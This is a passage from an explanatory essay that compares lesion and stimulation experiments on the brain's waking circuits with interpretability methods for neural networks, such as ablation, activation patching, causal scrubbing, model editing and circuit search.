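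Otchy's design is hard to repeat for waking because an animal recovering the ability to stay awake uses that ability every day, and the experimenter cannot prevent this practice. But the experimenter could still record from the basal forebrain and cortex from the moment of the damage, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC.

An ablated neural network is always like the finch in the first hour, because its later layers never adjust to the loss. Mean ablation approximates some of that adjustment by replacing the missing input with its average.

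### Stimulation as evidence

The locus coeruleus can promote waking without being needed for it. Stimulating its cells with light wakes a sleeping animal immediately, but Grady and colleagues cite evidence that rats that lost most of the noradrenaline axons in their cortex were awake as much as before. Other rats with extensive cell loss in the locus coeruleus were also awake for a normal amount of time each day, although they stayed awake for less time after an experimenter put new objects in their cages.

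Grady and colleagues describe both kinds of experiment for several other groups of cells:

| Cells | Stimulated | Silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Locus coeruleus, noradrenaline | Immediate waking from sleep | Small fall in waking, only in the dark period |
| Lateral hypothalamus, GABA | Waking | No prolonged sleepiness |
| Basal forebrain, GABA | Large increase in waking | Fall of 30% |
| Pedunculopontine nucleus, acetylcholine | No change in waking | Little or no change |

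Only the GABA cells of the basal forebrain both promote waking and noticeably reduce it when silenced. The simplest reading for the locus coeruleus is that its cells can wake an animal, but other cells usually keep it awake.

The result of stimulation also depends on the pattern of pulses. Harley and Yuan (2021), in *Locus Coeruleus Optogenetic Modulation*, conclude that stimulating the locus coeruleus in different patterns can have opposite effects on behaviour. Likewise, stimulating serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe with light at 20 pulses per second increased waking, but activating them with a designer drug made mice sleep slightly more. A stimulated cell may therefore have an effect that it never has at its natural firing rate.

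In a network, the equivalent of stimulation is adding to the activity along a direction. A researcher can combine this with ablation and vary both in steps. If the activity along a direction normally has a value of 2, the researcher can set it to 1, 0, −2 or 4 and measure the behaviour each time. If the direction represents favourable sentiment and the model uses it to write reviews, the reviews should become less favourable as the value falls and more favourable as it rises. As with the shifts in BERT, general damage would be unlikely to produce such opposite effects.

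Graded tests can still identify a direction that the network does not normally use. In the toy network with a dormant unit, removing half of the misleading direction lowers the output from 4 to 2, and removing all of it lowers the output to 0. The effect is proportional to the amount removed, although neither unit along that direction normally affects the output. Jouvet's graded raphe lesions had a similar weakness, because the cats' body temperature may have fallen too.

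### Copying activity from one run to another

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate causal tracing, a form of activation patching, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
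3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a chosen set of layers, overwrite the activations with those saved in step 1. The rest of the model runs as usual.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If "Seattle" rises to 0.6, the patch has restored (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 65%, of the loss.
5. Repeat for every token and layer to see where patching restores the answer.

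The experiment can also run in reverse, with activations from the noisy run copied into the clean one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe restoring a clean value as a test of sufficiency and inserting a noisy one as a test of necessity. Together, the two can separate cases that a single ablation confuses. Suppose parts A and B might both carry the answer:

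| Arrangement | Restore A in the noisy run | Disrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A is idle and B carries the answer | Answer stays lost | Answer survives |
| Either part is enough | Answer returns | Answer survives |
| Both parts are needed | Answer stays lost | Answer is lost |

Restoring A therefore distinguishes a redundant part from an idle one. It does not prove that the model normally relies on A, because the restored activity could act through a path that is usually inactive.

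Arousal researchers have done something like the restoring half by stimulating the basal forebrain after a midbrain cut. Grady and colleagues report that acetylcholine can also restore a fast EEG, but not when applied directly to the disconnected cortex, which suggests that it acts on a region of the forebrain below the cortex. However, electrical pulses and acetylcholine are crude substitutes for the activity that the cut removed. Nobody can record a cat's waking brain activity and play it back into the same cells after a lesion.

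Patching can also test what a part computes. Geiger and colleagues call patching an interchange intervention when it sets part of a network to the value that part would have on another chosen input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of units holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the group's activity from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. Random damage would rarely produce exactly 12, so a match on many pairs of inputs is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a fall in accuracy.

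### Causal scrubbing

Ablation usually targets parts a researcher believes are important. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests whether everything a hypothesis leaves out is unimportant.

A hypothesis about the two-name sentences might be that one head passes on only which name appears twice. To test this, the researcher replaces the head's output on each sentence with its output on another sentence that repeats the same name but differs in everything else. The researcher also replaces the outputs of the supposedly irrelevant heads with their outputs on random sentences. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before, so a drop in performance means the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

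Lindsley's burns at the sides of the midbrain had a similar purpose, since they destroyed tissue that should not matter if the tegmentum keeps the cortex active. Scrubbing is less disruptive than burning because each replacement is activity that the head produces on some input. But the replacements may still form a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally, so later layers can respond abnormally.

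A wrong hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel. If it omits one head that adds 2 to the right answer's score and another that subtracts 2, scrambling both together may leave the average score unchanged, even though each head affects the answer. Scrambling them separately would reveal the mistake.

### Localisation and editing

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that location should be a good place to edit the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the correct answer with a false one. They repeated the edit at different layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer.

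Tracing did not predict where editing worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

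Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so, so an edit to a different layer can override the stored information. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can control the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence for the tracing results, although the mismatch between the two methods does not refute them.

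Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which an edit seemed to confirm where a behavior was located in a model until they improved the control. They started from an earlier method for making a language model's answers more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones, and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs. Adding directions to 16 randomly chosen heads worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect.

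They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets now often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as an edit to all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked equally well on their own, although the classifier had not done well on any of them. The first comparison therefore showed only that the original method of choosing directions suited the 16 heads, not that truthfulness is located in them. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, and the study covered only one model and one set of questions.

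The locus coeruleus raises the same problem, because stimulating many other sites can also wake an animal. Waking an animal from one site is therefore little evidence that waking is localized there. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that such results from machine learning should also worry neuroscientists, who infer function from stimulation and silencing in much the same way.

### Networks that have learned nothing

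A method may give a convincing location for a function that the network does not have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity related to the photographs. It tested many points in the brain without correcting for how often a result would appear by chance.

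The paper gives a similar example from a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones more often than chance. Activations in an untrained network still depend on the words in the input, and some words are more common in favourable reviews, so the classifier could use information that the network passed along but had not learned to use.

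The paper proposes applying the same method to networks with the same design but random weights, and accepting a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. In classifier studies, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls it "a very low bar" because a result can be stronger than in random networks and still have the wrong explanation. It also recommends that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data and report its uncertainty. One reason is that the parts a search identifies can change markedly when researchers merely paraphrase the prompts, according to evidence cited in *Certified Circuits* (2026).

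Brain researchers have no animal with a randomly wired brain to use as a control. The closest they have is a sham operation, such as the one Jouvet used, in which the animal undergoes surgery but the target is left intact. This controls for the effects of surgery, but it cannot show how often the procedure would find a "sleep region" in tissue that had nothing to do with sleep.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

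Many neural network researchers look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that can still perform a task when everything else is ablated. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one such circuit. They trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may fail to show which algorithm a network uses. Méloux and colleagues studied a network that had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers found 85 different circuits in the network that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations that fitted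 its activity. When they used interchange interventions to compare the network with two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks in the study usually had more explanations, while those trained on several functions at once had fewer. Language models are very large but learn many tasks, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to them. Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need only help people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a function resides in one particular place.

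Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens by removing the least important connections step by step. They ran each search three times and obtained 75 circuits.

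The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but this is weaker evidence than usual that the models handle them differently. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. At least some of the differences came from the search, since repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits.

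A negative result like this could mean that the tests could not detect a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences within a single part.

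Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can do the same job, and Bayat Makou and colleagues make the comparison themselves. If waking is degenerate, two laboratories could each find a different set of cells that keeps an animal awake when the rest are silent, and each could publish its set as the waking system. Testing each laboratory's cells under the other's conditions would show whether the sets do different things.

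Choosing the smallest circuit would not settle the matter, because several can be equally small and the smallest is hard to find. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that the general search problem is intractable, meaning that no known method solves every case in practical time. The Transmitter reports that even finding approximate answers can be intractable.

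These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. Researchers can also work around the problem. *Circuit Stability* gives every connection a graded importance instead of deciding whether it belongs in the circuit, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated searches with provable guarantees. But an ordinary step-by-step search finds a circuit that works and may miss others that are smaller or equally good.

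### What full access to a network changes

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every value in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. This removes some of the limits on arousal experiments and leaves others:

| Limit in a brain | What changes in a network | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The extent of the damage is uncertain | The researcher knows exactly which values changed | Those values may carry several features |
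| Animals differ | Every test can use an identical copy | A network trained again may work differently |
| The brain changes between damage and test | The weights stay fixed | Other parts can compensate within the run |
| Effects on distant tissue go unrecorded | The researcher can record every later value | Later layers may still respond abnormally |
| Each animal can have only a few lesions | The researcher can test thousands of combinations | There are far too many to test them all |

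Even a researcher who has recorded every activation still has to decide whether to measure the function by accuracy, probability or something else.

Brains have natural parts that are easier to match across individuals than the parts of a neural network. The locus coeruleus is in roughly the same place in every mouse, and its cells share a chemical messenger and the genes needed to make it, so laboratories can target the same cells in different animals and compare the results with those from rats or people. If a researcher trains the same network design again from different random weights, the attention head in the same position may do something else. Directions in a network's activations are even less fixed, because they depend on the examples and the method that the researcher used to find them.

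The brain's natural parts also make the search smaller. The arousal groups of the upper brainstem and hypothalamus use seven main messengers, so silencing them by messenger gives only 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Testing each combination in eight mice would take 1,024 mice, which is expensive but possible. This approach depends on messengers being the right way to divide the cells. The parabrachial region, for example, contains several kinds of glutamate cell with different connections. If only one kind keeps an animal awake, silencing them all together could not identify it.
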